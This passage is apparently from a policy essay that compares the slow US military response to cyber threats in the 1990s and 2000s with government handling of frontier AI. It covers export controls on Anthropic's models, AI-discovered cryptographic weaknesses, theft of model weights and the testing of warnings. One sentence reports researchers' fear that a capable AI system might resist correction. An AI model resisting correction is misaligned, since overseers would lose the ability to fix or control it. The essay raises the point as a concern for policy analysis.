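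Ten days later, the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July. The response was quick but hard to call orderly, because the government used export controls to get its way just after choosing a voluntary system.

The response to the cryptographic weaknesses looks better, though it is only days old. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the Internet. The companies had told the US government first. Three days before the announcement, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their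 switch to newer standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery after a briefing from the United States, The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The NSA could react quickly partly because the replacement standards already existed and protecting those networks was already its job. Gates had a similar advantage in 2008, with two organizations ready to merge. But replacing cryptography on thousands of systems is maintenance, which the Pentagon has most often left unfinished. Healey counted at least seven wake-up calls in cyber conflict that officials promptly forgot, so the progress of the switch in 2027 will be better evidence of how well the response worked than the first week was.

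### Where the comparison breaks down

Private companies lead in AI and, as Lawfare observes, know what their models can do weeks or months before the institutions that have to defend against misuse. In 1997, by contrast, the government's own hackers were among the best in the world, and Minihan could arrange a demonstration with the Defense Department's permission. AI companies can also refuse the government's terms. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Assigning responsibility within the Defense Department would therefore settle less than it did in 1998.

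Armed forces use AI on land, at sea and in networks, much as they use electricity. It is not a place to fight in, so the label "domain" fits it even less well than it fits cyberspace. *AI is Like…*, a review of AI metaphors, lists comparisons with everything from software to a brain and warns against adopting them without reflection. Leaders still have to accept warnings about AI and provide people and money, but a new domain or a single command may be the wrong thing to wait for.

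The public is already worried about AI. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), AP-NORC found that 64 percent of US adults thought so. In the late 1990s, by contrast, the results of Eligible Receiver were secret, and few voters had an opinion on military networks. Public concern makes AI harder for officials to ignore, but it doesn't determine what they should do, and it could push them into symbolic gestures such as a new name.

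With AI, the damage from a late response may also be harder to repair. Technicians could wipe the computers infected by the 2008 worm, but if a foreign government steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), nobody can get every copy back. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends protecting weights partly for this reason. Some researchers also fear that a capable enough AI system might resist correction, though the history of cyberspace offers no evidence of how likely that is.

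### The warnings that proved wrong

The most serious objection to learning from this case is that it was chosen because the warning proved at least partly right. In the late 1950s, Air Force intelligence and many politicians warned that the Soviet Union was gaining a commanding lead in long-range missiles, but by 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was well ahead. Someone who studied only that case would conclude that officials accept warnings too quickly. The cyber case also includes a false alarm, since the "electronic Pearl Harbor" that advocates predicted in the 1990s has not happened.

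The objection is right that the slow recognition of cyberspace is no evidence that warnings about AI are true, and that it can't justify a very expensive response. But in both the missile gap and Eligible Receiver, a realistic look at the facts did more to test the warning than years of argument. Satellites refuted the warning of a missile gap, and in four days Eligible Receiver's red team confirmed the cyber warning, though only the part it tested.

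Warnings about AI can be sorted in the same way. Testers can find out whether a model can break into a defended network by letting it try. It is much harder to test whether AI will upset the balance of power. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises in which participants play a meeting of the National Security Council's senior members during an AI crisis. These resemble RAND's 1995 exercise on information warfare and, like it, can probably show whether officials have a plan but not whether the crisis is likely.

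Putting someone in charge of the problem is another measure that would be useful even if the worst predictions are wrong. JTF-CND had about two dozen posts, and within months it had given the services a common vocabulary for reporting intrusions, which was useful whether or not an "electronic Pearl Harbor" ever came. An equivalent for AI would need a full-time leader, some staff and the authority to get answers from the rest of the department. The steering committee has two very senior co-chairs with other jobs, and Congress has given it no staff.
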